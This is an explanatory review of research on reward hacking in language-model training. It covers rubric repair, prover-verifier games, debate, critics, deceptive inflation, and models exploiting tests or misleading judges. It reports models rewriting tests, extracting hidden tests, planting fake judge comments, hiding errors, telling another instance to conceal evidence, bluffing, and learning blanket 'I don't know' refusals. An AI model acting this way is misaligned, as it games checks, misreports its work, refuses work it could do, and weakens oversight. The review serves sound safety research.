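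They tested the rubrics on nine sets of paired answers in which the better one was already known. Repaired rubrics favoured the better answer 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote directly and 74.0% for the best competing method. The number of criteria barely changed, so the gain came from better criteria. Accuracy was lower, at 71.7%, when the attacking model only described possible flaws instead of writing out the bad answers, perhaps because some of those flaws weren't real.

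In this approach, the model that confirms flaws can be wrong, and its mistakes then become part of the rubric. The attacks also come from a model told to look for gaps, and a policy in training may find others. MetaRubric's revisions avoid that problem by using the policy's own answers, but they aim to clarify existing requirements rather than add missing ones.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained three policies on repaired rubrics, and these policies scored best in 13 of 15 comparisons with other ways of writing rubrics. The advantage held after corrections for length and formatting, which the researchers call indirect evidence of less reward hacking. GPT-4.1 judged these comparisons, and one of the benchmarks was Arena-Hard. A policy that refused to write had scored 89.6% on Arena-Hard with the same judge and the same kind of correction. There is no sign that the policies trained on repaired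 rubrics did anything similar, but their scores alone couldn't reveal it.

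## Training answers to survive a checker or an opponent

Better rubrics and stronger judges reduce the number of wrong answers that earn a reward. Researchers have also tried to design training so that the most convincing answer is usually the correct one. They either train the judge on convincing errors or reward an opponent for exposing them.

### Correct solutions that people can't check

Where developers know the right answers, they could reward correctness directly. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, used PPO to train a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems, with an exact check of the final answer as the reward. Accuracy rose, but the solutions grew longer as the model began to solve each problem in several ways. Late in training, the text became largely unintelligible, although the model still reached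 correct answers.

Contractors then had 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct. They judged the starting model's solutions reliably, but were slower and less accurate on the trained model's. The decline was greatest on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, where checking matters most.

If only the final answer is checked, a policy can lose the readability of its working without losing reward. But the programming control by Wen and colleagues suggests that training on correctness doesn't always hurt people's judgement. Their evaluators had far more time and could run the code, whereas 45 seconds is hardly enough to read several solutions to the same problem.

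### A verifier trained on convincing errors

To keep solutions readable, Kirchner and colleagues used a prover-verifier game, an idea Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scores them. The prompt gives the prover either a helpful or a sneaky role. The helpful prover earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover earns one for wrong solutions that do.

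Each round of training has two phases. First, the verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using known answers as labels. Its training data is a balanced mix of solutions from the starting model and from the provers of earlier rounds. The prover then trains against this verifier on a separate set of problems. In the next round both models start afresh, but the verifier's training data now includes the latest prover's solutions, including incorrect ones that the previous verifier scored highly.

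The prover's reward depends on how a solution's verifier score compares with the average for the same problem and role. A solution above the average receives the difference as its reward if it fits the role, and minus the difference if it doesn't. Any other solution receives −1, whether or not it is correct. Here is an invented group of four:

| Solution | Verifier score relative to average | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
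|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, very convincing | +1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Wrong, fairly convincing | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Correct, unconvincing | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong, very unconvincing | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, a correct solution that the verifier can't follow gets a lower reward than a wrong one that it finds fairly convincing. Kirchner and colleagues chose this deliberately. They also tried a flat penalty for every solution that didn't fit its role, but the verifier did not steadily become harder to fool. They suspect that solutions from the two roles quickly came to differ in style, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning much about correctness.

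With the first reward, the sneaky prover needed more and more training steps to find convincing wrong solutions. The helpful prover's accuracy rose from round to round, and contractors became faster and more accurate at checking its work. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the starting model's and were correct substantially more often. Training did not use the contractors' verdicts, yet solutions that a small model could check were also easier for people to check.

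The sneaky prover's errors became subtler over the rounds, such as a single mistake in turning a sentence into an equation, and contractors spotted fewer of them. The finding about contractors comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues consider flawed, but the trend is what one would expect. The same training that produces a policy with readable answers also produces one that is good at misleading people, although the researchers note that its errors could help train critics.

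Retraining the verifier may not be enough without the two roles. In another experiment, the prover's only reward was the verifier's score, and each new verifier learned from the resulting solutions. The verifiers generally became harder to exploit, but contractors' accuracy did not change significantly. That comparison also comes from a flawed pilot, so it is weak evidence.

The verifier's size matters too. Training followed the same course when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. A verifier ten times smaller than the smallest of these made training unstable, and one as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, though they can't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

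In theory, the game has the right goal. Kirchner and colleagues call a prover checkable if its solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them but rejects every wrong solution that a similar prover could write. They prove that a checkable prover is possible exactly when the game has an equilibrium in which the verifier commits to a strategy first and the prover gives its best response. The proof assumes a prover that can produce any solution, and real training may never reach the equilibrium.

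Training both models requires known answers. Developers use judges mostly where such answers don't exist, so they would have to hope that a model trained to write checkable maths also writes checkable arguments about other subjects. The experiments did not test this, because they covered only one fairly easy set of problems.

### The accuracy cost of checkable solutions

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the helpful prover solved 60% of problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correctness. Researchers call this loss the legibility tax. The reward contributes to it by penalizing correct solutions that a small verifier can't follow. The model also has to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it, and the best text for one purpose may not suit the other.

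Kim and Lee separate solving a problem from making the solution checkable. They first train a solver for correctness alone and then leave it unchanged. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's solution so that a verifier can check it, while keeping the final answer. A sneaky translator is given the correct answer so that it can avoid it, and it writes convincing wrong solutions that are used to train the verifier. The solver and the translators started from Llama 2 7B, and the verifier from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

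| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver plus translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, as in the original game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. The comparison with the single prover is less informative because that model could not reason before writing its proof, which Kim and Lee acknowledge could be another main cause of its low score. The translations became shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee ran no tests with people, so it is still unknown whether anyone finds them easier to check.

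The solver is wrong on 43% of the problems, and the translator has to write up those answers too. The reward penalizes convincing versions of them, but not enough. With four versions per problem, a version that scores above the group's average loses at most about 1.7 points, while one that scores below it loses 2. Training therefore still favors a wrong answer that looks somewhat better than average, and the verifier has to catch it. A person who reads the translation without the verifier lacks that protection.

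### Debate before a weaker judge

Debate leaves the judge unchanged and adds an opponent. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two agents by self-play in a zero-sum game. The agents take turns making short statements, and a human judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.

The judge doesn't need to understand the whole question. As OpenAI explained the idea, the debaters can narrow their disagreement to simpler and simpler factual disputes until they reach a claim the judge can check directly. If they disagree about the total of a 300-line budget, one debater can point to the line where 12 × 15 appears as 190, and the judge can check that line instead of adding up the whole budget. The method works only if defending a true answer is easier than defending a false one.

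*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with QuALITY. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo argued for opposite answers over three rounds. They could read the story but the judge could not, and a tool marked which of their quotations were genuine. The comparison was consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. The adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

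| Judge's source of help | Accuracy of model judges | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| One adviser | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

The researchers then made the speakers more persuasive, mainly by best-of-n selection using another model's ratings of persuasiveness. This raised the judge's accuracy in debates because it helped the side with the correct answer more than its opponent. It lowered accuracy when the judge heard from a single adviser, because it helped the adviser more when it was arguing for a wrong answer. This is selection rather than training, but it is the clearest evidence that optimizing for persuasiveness can raise or lower a judge's accuracy depending on whether an opponent argues back.

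Arithmetic explains part of the contrast. If an adviser is right half the time, a judge who always believes it is also right half the time. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a researcher who worked on the follow-up study said that the model judge believed the adviser about 90% of the time. Such a judge can be right at most 60% of the time, by accepting every correct answer and rejecting a fifth of the wrong ones. Debate has no such ceiling, because the judge must always reject one of the two sides.

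The follow-up, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), addressed this problem with a better-calibrated judge. It also went beyond selection, using a multi-turn version of DPO to train a Llama model to debate. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more skilled. According to the talk, only debate produced a significant improvement of this kind, although the team had added further versions of consultancy.

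### Debate when the judge can see everything

Both studies hid the story from the judge, so the debaters could help simply by quoting it. But in many practical tasks, a judge can see the whole program or proof and still miss the error. Zachary Kenton and others found weak or no gains from debate under those conditions in 2024, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026).

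Elasky and colleagues tried to find out when it does help. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and the same model, acting as a critic, agreed or disagreed and gave reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. The gains below are in macro-F1, the balanced accuracy measure Mahmoud and colleagues used for their judges.

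| Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain from debate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | +1.4, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2, not significant |

In the three successful pairs, the false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 points, while judges rejected correct solutions about as often as before. The critic could point to something specific, such as an input on which the program fails.

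In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. In the other pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking of its own once it had seen a critique. Because the two differences occurred together, the experiment can't show which matters more, and five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Still, developers could measure both before relying on a critic. The gain also depended on the prompt, and a simpler one halved it for the larger Qwen pair.

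*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) provides more limited evidence about people than its title suggests. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, such as supersonic aircraft, before and after reading a debate. About half began with a false general belief about the subject. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

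The rise is statistically significant, but with around 100 people per experiment, 57.6% is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The 9-point difference between the two groups' final scores could also be due to chance. When the researchers asked about a related topic instead of the one debated, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this was far from significant.

Among model judges, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4% and lowered that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 85.3% to 79.0%, although the drop could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also tested groups of three to seven judges. Weighted voting raised the accuracy of human judges from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no method of combining model judges improved accuracy significantly. This is consistent with the earlier evidence that models share many of their errors.

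### Critiques for human raters

Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique gave model judges most of the benefit of debate, and that further rounds made no measurable difference. A single critique may also be enough for human raters. They cite a 2022 study by Saunders and others, which showed that model-written critiques help people find flaws in summaries. Larger models wrote better critiques, but their own outputs were also harder to critique, so a critic doesn't automatically improve as fast as the policy it examines.

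McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained critics with RLHF to point out problems in code. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the model's critique to a person's in 63% of cases. This measures approval, which a critique can win with a convincing but false objection. Better evidence is that, in human evaluation, the critics caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. They also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless", mostly in tasks that didn't involve code.

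The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead a rater to reject correct work. This problem grows as the policy improves and fewer programs are faulty. Suppose that 20 of 100 programs are faulty, and a critic objects to 16 of those and to 20 of the 80 sound ones. Only 16 of its 36 objections are then justified. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer that didn't exist. This fits what Elasky and colleagues describe for model judges, that critiques help most when the recipient checks them.

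### Using debate as the training reward

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, Google DeepMind, August 2026) is the most direct test of debate as a remedy. It trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition maths, with the weaker Flash Lite as a judge that stayed unchanged during training. The model wrote solutions and, under a different prompt, critiques of them. If six of the judge's eight votes accepted a solution, for example, the solution earned 0.75 and the critique 0.25. The researchers used the known answers only to measure the results.

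Without a critic, the policy learned to deceive the judge by inserting comments that appeared to come from the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, it did this about 90% of the time. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts remained reliable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak.

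The peak with debate was only slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without a critic. Training on the known answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Staying at the peak matters more in practice, because a developer without known answers can't tell when to stop training. Debate also makes training slower and more expensive.

The critic was not honest either. The researchers had told it to confirm correct solutions but rewarded it for getting them rejected, and late in training it rarely conceded. It pointed out steps that the solution had really skipped, but also quibbled over the wording of problems. In early experiments without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing at great length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think that without a restriction like this, debate training probably leads to exploiting the judge by default.

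A weaker judge made the critic's behaviour worse. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning and limited it to 50 words, the critic invented quotations and made false accusations in capital letters. Letting the policy reply to the critique restored accuracy almost to its level with the ordinary judge, though the replies also became more aggressive.

Solutions can remain accurate despite a good deal of this bluffing. In a method like GRPO, a critic that lowers every solution's score by the same amount leaves the advantages unchanged. Bluffing does harm when it works better against correct solutions than against wrong ones. It also does harm when it always works, because the policy then learns nothing. This may explain a less favourable result that Kenton and colleagues attribute to Wells and others, from a study that also used maths and a weaker judge. The solutions became more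 accurate even though the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections.

It is less clear whether the critic has to be trained. In DeepMind's preliminary experiments, critics that didn't learn alongside the policy were no better than no critic. But Kenton and colleagues also cite a study by Gould and others that used best-of-n selection instead of training. In that study, adding a critic improved accuracy, and optimizing the critic contributed little. The two findings may be compatible, because selection changes a policy only slightly, perhaps too little for it to learn how to get past an unchanging critic.

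Training a critic to be truthful is also hard. DeepMind's critic learned to recognize wrong solutions when it was trained as a classifier on known answers, but it improved only slowly when it was rewarded for persuading the judge of the correct verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its feedback too noisy, so a critic that can recognize an error may still fail to convince the judge of it.

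### Errors that nobody can point to

All these methods rely on someone being able to expose a wrong answer in terms the judge can follow. Some flawed arguments, which researchers call obfuscated arguments, make this very hard. Suppose a false conclusion rests on 1,000 steps, exactly one of which is wrong, and neither the opponent nor the judge can tell which. The opponent may have good reason to think the conclusion is false, but if it challenges a step at random, that step will be sound 99.9% of the time, and the side with the wrong answer will appear to have won the point.

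The replies so far are theoretical. Elasky and colleagues describe two, both by Brown-Cohen and others. Doubly-efficient debate, from 2023, uses protocols in which an honest debater needs only a manageable amount of computation and a dishonest one gains nothing from exponentially more. Prover-estimator debate, from 2025, deals with obfuscation more directly. One player breaks the argument into steps and the other estimates how likely each step is to be true, so the estimator doesn't have to identify the false one. In the example, the estimator could give every step a probability of 99.9%, as one would expect if there is a single error somewhere. None of the experiments described here used either approach.

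DeepMind's word limits stop critics from winning by length alone, but a critic with 150 words can't expose an error that takes a page to explain. The prover-verifier game avoids this conflict by making the prover responsible for being clear. It penalizes a solution that the verifier can't follow, even if nobody finds a mistake in it. It also penalizes correct answers that have no short, checkable justification.

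## How misleading a judge differs from exploiting a leaky test

The result of an exact check depends on a property of the output or of its execution. A program can pass a leaky test by recognizing the test inputs and returning stored answers. A judge's verdict depends on what the judge believes after looking at the output, usually with limited time and knowledge, so a wrong output earns reward by giving the judge a false belief. Debate and prover-verifier games matter only where the reward depends on convincing someone, so they don't matter for exact checks.

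### Deceptive inflation

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a formal definition of this failure. They assume raters who see only part of what happened, for example a log of an agent's commands but not the state of the computer. Every course of events then has a true value and an estimated value, which is what the rater thinks it is worth after reading the log. If the estimate is too high, the difference is the overestimation error. A policy π shows deceptive inflation relative to the truly best policy π_ref if

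$$\bar{E}^+(\pi) > \bar{E}^+(\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) > J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where Ē⁺ is the average overestimation error and J_obs is the average estimated value. In words, raters overrate the policy by more than they overrate the best one, and it also looks better to them.

In one example, an agent has to install graphics software and can add a command that hides error messages. If the installation fails with its errors hidden, the log is silent, and the rater can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. Suppose the rater thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure and an 80% chance that the agent did nothing, which is worth 0. With invented values, the outcomes look like this:

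| Outcome | True value | Rater's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Installation succeeds | 4 | 4 |
| Installation fails, errors visible | −2 | −2 |
| Installation fails, errors hidden | −4 | 0.2 × (−4) + 0.8 × 0 = −0.8 |

If half of all installations succeed, an agent that leaves errors visible is worth 1 on average, and the rater also values it at 1. An agent that hides errors is worth 0, but the rater values it at 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−0.8) = 1.6, so training on the rater's judgments favours hiding errors. If the rater suspected a hidden failure more than half the time, they would value a silent log at less than −2, and training would favour leaving errors visible. In the original example, a small simulation switched between the two behaviours exactly at the predicted threshold.

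Lang and colleagues also prove that an optimal policy under RLHF must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, provided that the same events always produce the same log and the truly best policy is not also optimal under RLHF. Overjustification means sacrificing real value to stop people from underrating the work, for instance by filling the log with details that nobody wants.

In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, a co-author of the paper, compares deceptive inflation to a child who sweeps dirt under the couch instead of cleaning. The definition requires only that trial and error has led to behaviour that makes people overrate the result. By design, it does not depend on what the agent knows or intends, so it also fits the robot hand that only appeared to grasp its object.

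### Ties and rankings

Suppose a test gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and passes every correct solution. An exploit can't score above 1, so at best it ties with a correct solution. Under a KL penalty, outputs with equal rewards keep their starting ratio, which means that the outcome depends on how common each was before training:

| Starting policy | Limit as the penalty weight β approaches zero |
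|---|---|
| 20% correct, 1% exploiting, 79% failing | 20/21 = 95% correct, 5% exploiting |
| 0.1% correct, 1% exploiting, 98.9% failing | 9% correct, 1/1.1 = 91% exploiting |

A judge can do more damage than a leaky test because it can score a wrong answer above a right one. For example, a judge might accept convincing wrong answers every time and correct ones 80% of the time. Even if correct answers start out 20 times as common as the convincing wrong ones, their share falls to 27% at β = 0.05 and approaches zero as β does.

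The same thing happens with a test that rejects correct work at random. If programs sometimes run over a time limit because the machine is busy, the test might fail one correct program in five, while an exploit that skips the computation always passes. The average rewards are then 0.8 and 1, as with the judge. Consistent rejections are less harmful in this calculation. If the test always fails the same fifth of the correct solutions, the other four fifths still tie with the exploit, and the share of correct outputs approaches 16/17, or 94%, as training continues.

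Experiments with random errors suggest that rejecting some correct work does fairly little harm to training. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO averaged 48.4% on six benchmarks with a clean verifier. The average fell to 47.8% when the verifier rejected 10% of correct answers and to 46.8% when it accepted 10% of wrong ones. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also tested much higher error rates, in training on code. The peak unit-test score was 0.892 with both error rates at 5%. It was 0.896 when the verifier rejected half of the correct programs, 0.878 when it accepted half of the wrong ones, and 0.781 when it did both. Most settings had only one run, so the smaller differences mean little. Random rejections become dangerous when an exploit passes every time, and neither experiment included such an exploit.

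Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, explain why random errors do so little harm. Let J be the share of correct answers that the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. In their simplified model of GRPO, the share p of wrong answers changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, wrong answers die out, and noise affects only how long this takes. If J is zero, training favours neither side, and if J is negative, wrong answers take over. When the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python problems with artificial errors, the direction of learning reversed at J = 0, as predicted.

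But J is a poor guide to how training against a leaky test will turn out. In the table above, the policy that ends up exploiting the test 91% of the time starts with J = 0.99, since only about 1% of its wrong outputs pass. Training removes the outputs that fail until the only wrong ones left are exploits, which all pass. By then J has fallen to zero and the tie remains. With a judge that prefers convincing errors, J keeps falling and becomes negative. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that the rates can drift, in which case their equation gives only the current direction.

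Their model also suggests that when several correct solutions are equally good, the one that was most common at the start may eventually take over under GRPO. If the same applies to exploits, one exploit could displace twenty different correct approaches that each started out slightly rarer.

The tie is also weak because a policy's attempts to write a correct solution sometimes fail. If a single exploit works on every problem, a habit of exploiting earns a reward of 1 each time, while a habit of attempting honest solutions earns, on average, only the policy's success rate. The 95% figure assumes that the policy learns which solutions are correct for each problem, but a real network also learns habits that carry over between problems.

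Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, show how much the supply of correct solutions matters. They trained 3- and 4-billion-parameter models on medium and hard LeetCode programming problems. The models could overwrite the function that ran the tests, although nothing in the prompt suggested it. In the first ten or so training steps, both models often rewrote the tests but included assertions that their own programs failed. The models then went back to trying to solve the problems, but mostly failed. After about 25 steps they returned to rewriting the tests, now replacing the assertions with print statements that always pass, and this strategy soon dominated. The pattern appeared with all five random seeds for both models.

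With easier problems, the 4-billion-parameter model kept solving them and never returned to exploiting the tests, but the smaller model solved fewer and did return to it. Wu and Tang also tried keeping the original problems and limiting how many correct solutions could contribute to each update. The lower the limit, the sooner both models went back to rewriting tests. This is a cleaner test because it changes how much reward comes from correct solutions without changing the problems' difficulty.

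### Detecting and repairing the two failures

An independent check can often expose a test exploit with little effort. For example, rerunning the original tests is enough to catch a program that passed by rewriting them. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave seven AI agents machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts planted in them, and recomputed the score of every finished solution. Two model judges received these scores along with records of what each agent had read and written, and classified 57% of runs as reward hacking. Adding a validation rule to the prompt lowered the rate only from 60% to 54%.

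*EvilGenie* (2025) found that held-out tests and model judges both help to detect exploits by programming agents, but that neither is foolproof. A program can fail a held-out test because of an ordinary bug. Some agents also tried to exploit the visible tests and still failed them, so examining only programs that pass the visible tests would miss these attempts.

When a policy has misled a judge, the equivalent of rerunning the tests is establishing the truth independently. Doing this for the reading questions used by Wen and colleagues took three to five people with no time limit. For open-ended work, there may be no agreed truth to establish.

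Even after an evaluator has exposed the cheating, it may be unclear how well the model would have done honestly. METR (2026), an organization that tests frontier AI models, ran into this with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. It detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested on the same setup. In one task, the model packed code into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores such attempts:

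| Detected cheating counts as | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR considers none of these figures robust. When a model cheats on a task, the result provides no evidence about whether it could have done the task properly, and discarding those results left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

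Developers can also fix a test more directly than they can fix a judge. Wu and Tang acknowledge that removing write access to the tests would close the loophole in the LeetCode experiment. Hiding the scoring code may help too. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), OpenAI's o3 exploited tasks from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, more than 43 times as often as tasks from HCAST, a broader set of software tasks. On one RE-Bench task it did so in every run. The model could see the whole scoring function in RE-Bench, which may explain the difference, but the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and they ran with different supporting software. Hiding tests has limits, though, because a capable model may try to extract them, as GPT-5.6 Sol did.

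Repairing a judge means changing what it can see or how it interprets what it sees. Lang and colleagues examined the best case, in which the developer knows what the rater would believe after reading any log. Taking these beliefs into account recovered the best policy in three of four simulated cases. This correction can fail in general, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. No number of comparisons between such logs can reveal how the rater would value each kind of installation separately, but a fuller log would help.

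The people or models that evaluate a finished policy are more likely to share a judge's errors than a test's. METR's reviewers looked for signs that the tests did not check for. By contrast, OpenAI's A/B tests of the sycophantic GPT-4o update relied on user approval much like the approval rewarded in training. The theory from Lang and colleagues predicts such shared errors, because evaluators with the same incomplete logs and beliefs as the judge will overrate the policy in the same way. They support this with proofs and toy examples, not with studies of real evaluators.

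Developers do notice test exploits. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges cases of cheating in its own documentation for GPT-5.6. METR finds it reassuring that this misbehaviour was so overt, since it suggests that OpenAI would also catch more dangerous tendencies. If future models showed much less of it, METR would worry that they had learned to evade detection. Some of the incidents OpenAI reported involved the model telling another instance of itself to conceal evidence. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR states that the review did not change its conclusions. Developers can only report the exploits they detect, so these reports can't show that test exploits are usually visible.

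### Whether reviewers share the error

None of this clearly establishes a difference in kind. A thin test suite also shows only part of a program's behaviour, since it covers just a few inputs, and the developer concludes from a pass that the program works. Although the test has no beliefs, the developer who relies on it does, so if the test report replaces the log in Lang's definition, an exploit inflates the developer's estimate in the same way.

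The contrast between ties and rankings doesn't always separate judges from tests either. Some judges can't tell right answers from convincing wrong ones and accept both equally often, so the two tie. Tests that return a number can produce a ranking. If the reward is a program's measured speed, a program that tampers with the clock can beat every program that doesn't. The near-empty answers that fooled model judges would not have fooled any reader, so they look more like test exploits than persuasion.

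Perhaps what matters is whether the people who review the work share the error in the training reward. If so, it should predict what goes unnoticed better than the type of reward does. Four cases from the studies above allow a rough test:

| Source of reward | Reviewers don't share the error | Reviewers share the error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact check | Rewritten LeetCode tests are plain to anyone who reads the code | After training on the two simplest tests, people accepted 48% of wrong programs, up from 30% |
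| Judge | Near-empty answers are plain to anyone who reads them | Shoppers rated a misleading chatbot 3.74 out of 5 and an honest one 3.69 |

Whether people notice the problem depends on whether they share the judge's error. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, the same buyers rated the misleading chatbot much lower once they learned what they had actually bought. The chatbot and its past answers had not changed, but the buyers no longer shared the error.

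Four cases chosen for their contrast can't prove a rule, and the explanation is circular if the only evidence that evaluators share the reward's errors is that they were fooled. Those shared errors need to be measured before training. In Wen and colleagues' pilot data for programming, the two-test reward matched evaluators' verdicts more closely than it matched true correctness, which suggested that evaluators and the reward would tend to miss the same faults. A developer could make the same comparison before training any policy.

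Shared error helps to explain whether anyone notices the wrong outputs, but not how many there will be. That number depends on how the reward ranks them and how often the policy produces each kind. A developer who replaces a judge with a good test may get fewer wrong outputs, but the remaining ones will be easier to find only if the reviewers look at something the test doesn't check.

The model's internal activations are one possible source of such information. Wu and Tang extracted a direction associated with taking shortcuts from pairs of everyday sentences unrelated to programming. It separated exploits from other outputs with an AUROC of 97.0%, compared with 51–57% for unrelated directions such as formality. The probe that Wen and colleagues applied to their misleading policies did much worse, perhaps because rewriting a test is a more distinct action than writing a subtly wrong program.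 This is only a guess, since the two studies also used different models and methods.

### Claims that an exact check leaves out

An exact check of the final answer rejects a wrong one however persuasive the explanation is, but people also read the explanation and the stated confidence, which don't affect the reward. In the experiment by Kirchner and colleagues, training on correct answers alone made the solutions unreadable. Stated confidence can also become unreliable. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Presenting the guess as certain doesn't lower the reward.

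One remedy is to score the stated confidence too, using the Brier score as a penalty. This is the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, claiming 90% confidence gives an average penalty of 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.81 = 0.57. Claiming 30% gives 0.21, the lowest possible average.

A check can also confirm one answer but not its opposite. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) study a model that must say whether a Python function is correct. If it answers "buggy" and gives an input on which the function fails, a program can confirm the claim. Passing tests can't establish that a function is correct, so a reward for answering "correct" also rewards the model when the function has a fault the tests miss. To represent those missed faults, they always give "correct" a reward of b without running any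 tests. A valid counterexample gets a reward of r, and an invalid one gets nothing.

If a valid counterexample gets a reward of r and the model finds one at a rate p, trying to find one gets an average reward of pr. Calling a buggy program correct, which the paper calls a bluff, always gets a reward of b. In any GRPO group that contains both, the bluff has the higher expected advantage when b is greater than pr. One of the paper's code models starts with p = 0.735, so with r = 1, bluffing has the higher expected advantage whenever b is above 0.735. The reward can therefore teach the model to call buggy programs correct even though the checker makes no mistakes about counterexamples.

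They tested this threshold on two code models, logic puzzles and school-level maths. They counted a run as collapsed if the model ended up giving the honest answer at most 20% of the time. No run with pr/b above 1 collapsed. Some runs slightly below 1 also recovered, because training with a checker improves the counterexamples, which raises p. As a control, they used a "lottery" that rewarded attempts at random, at the model's starting success rate. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, all nine lottery runs collapsed. Five of the nine runs with a checker also became less honest at first, but they recovered and ended at least 60% honest. So the outcome depends on whether the model's honest attempts improve before they become too rare to learn from, which is the race in the paper's title.

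The threshold alone doesn't describe the whole course of training. "Correct" is the right answer for half of the programs, and learning to give that answer for them makes the model give it more often for buggy programs too. At pr/b = 1.25, both code models almost stopped reporting bugs before slowly recovering. Raising the reward for finding bugs isn't a safe fix, because at pr/b = 3 the models ended up calling only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct, down from 80% and 74% before training. At pr/b = 2, they ended close to their original rates.

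Penalizing wrong answers can fail in a similar way. In the maths experiment, a correct answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong answer lost points. The model was initially about 70% accurate. With a penalty of roughly 3 points it kept answering, but with a penalty of roughly 9 it learned to say "I don't know" to almost everything, including problems it could solve. A user would see a cautious model, with no obvious sign that the caution was unjustified.

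These experiments used models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, with one run per setting for the code models. They did not test written explanations or numerical confidence, so while they show how an exact checker can reward an unsupported claim, they don't measure how often deployed models learn to make one.

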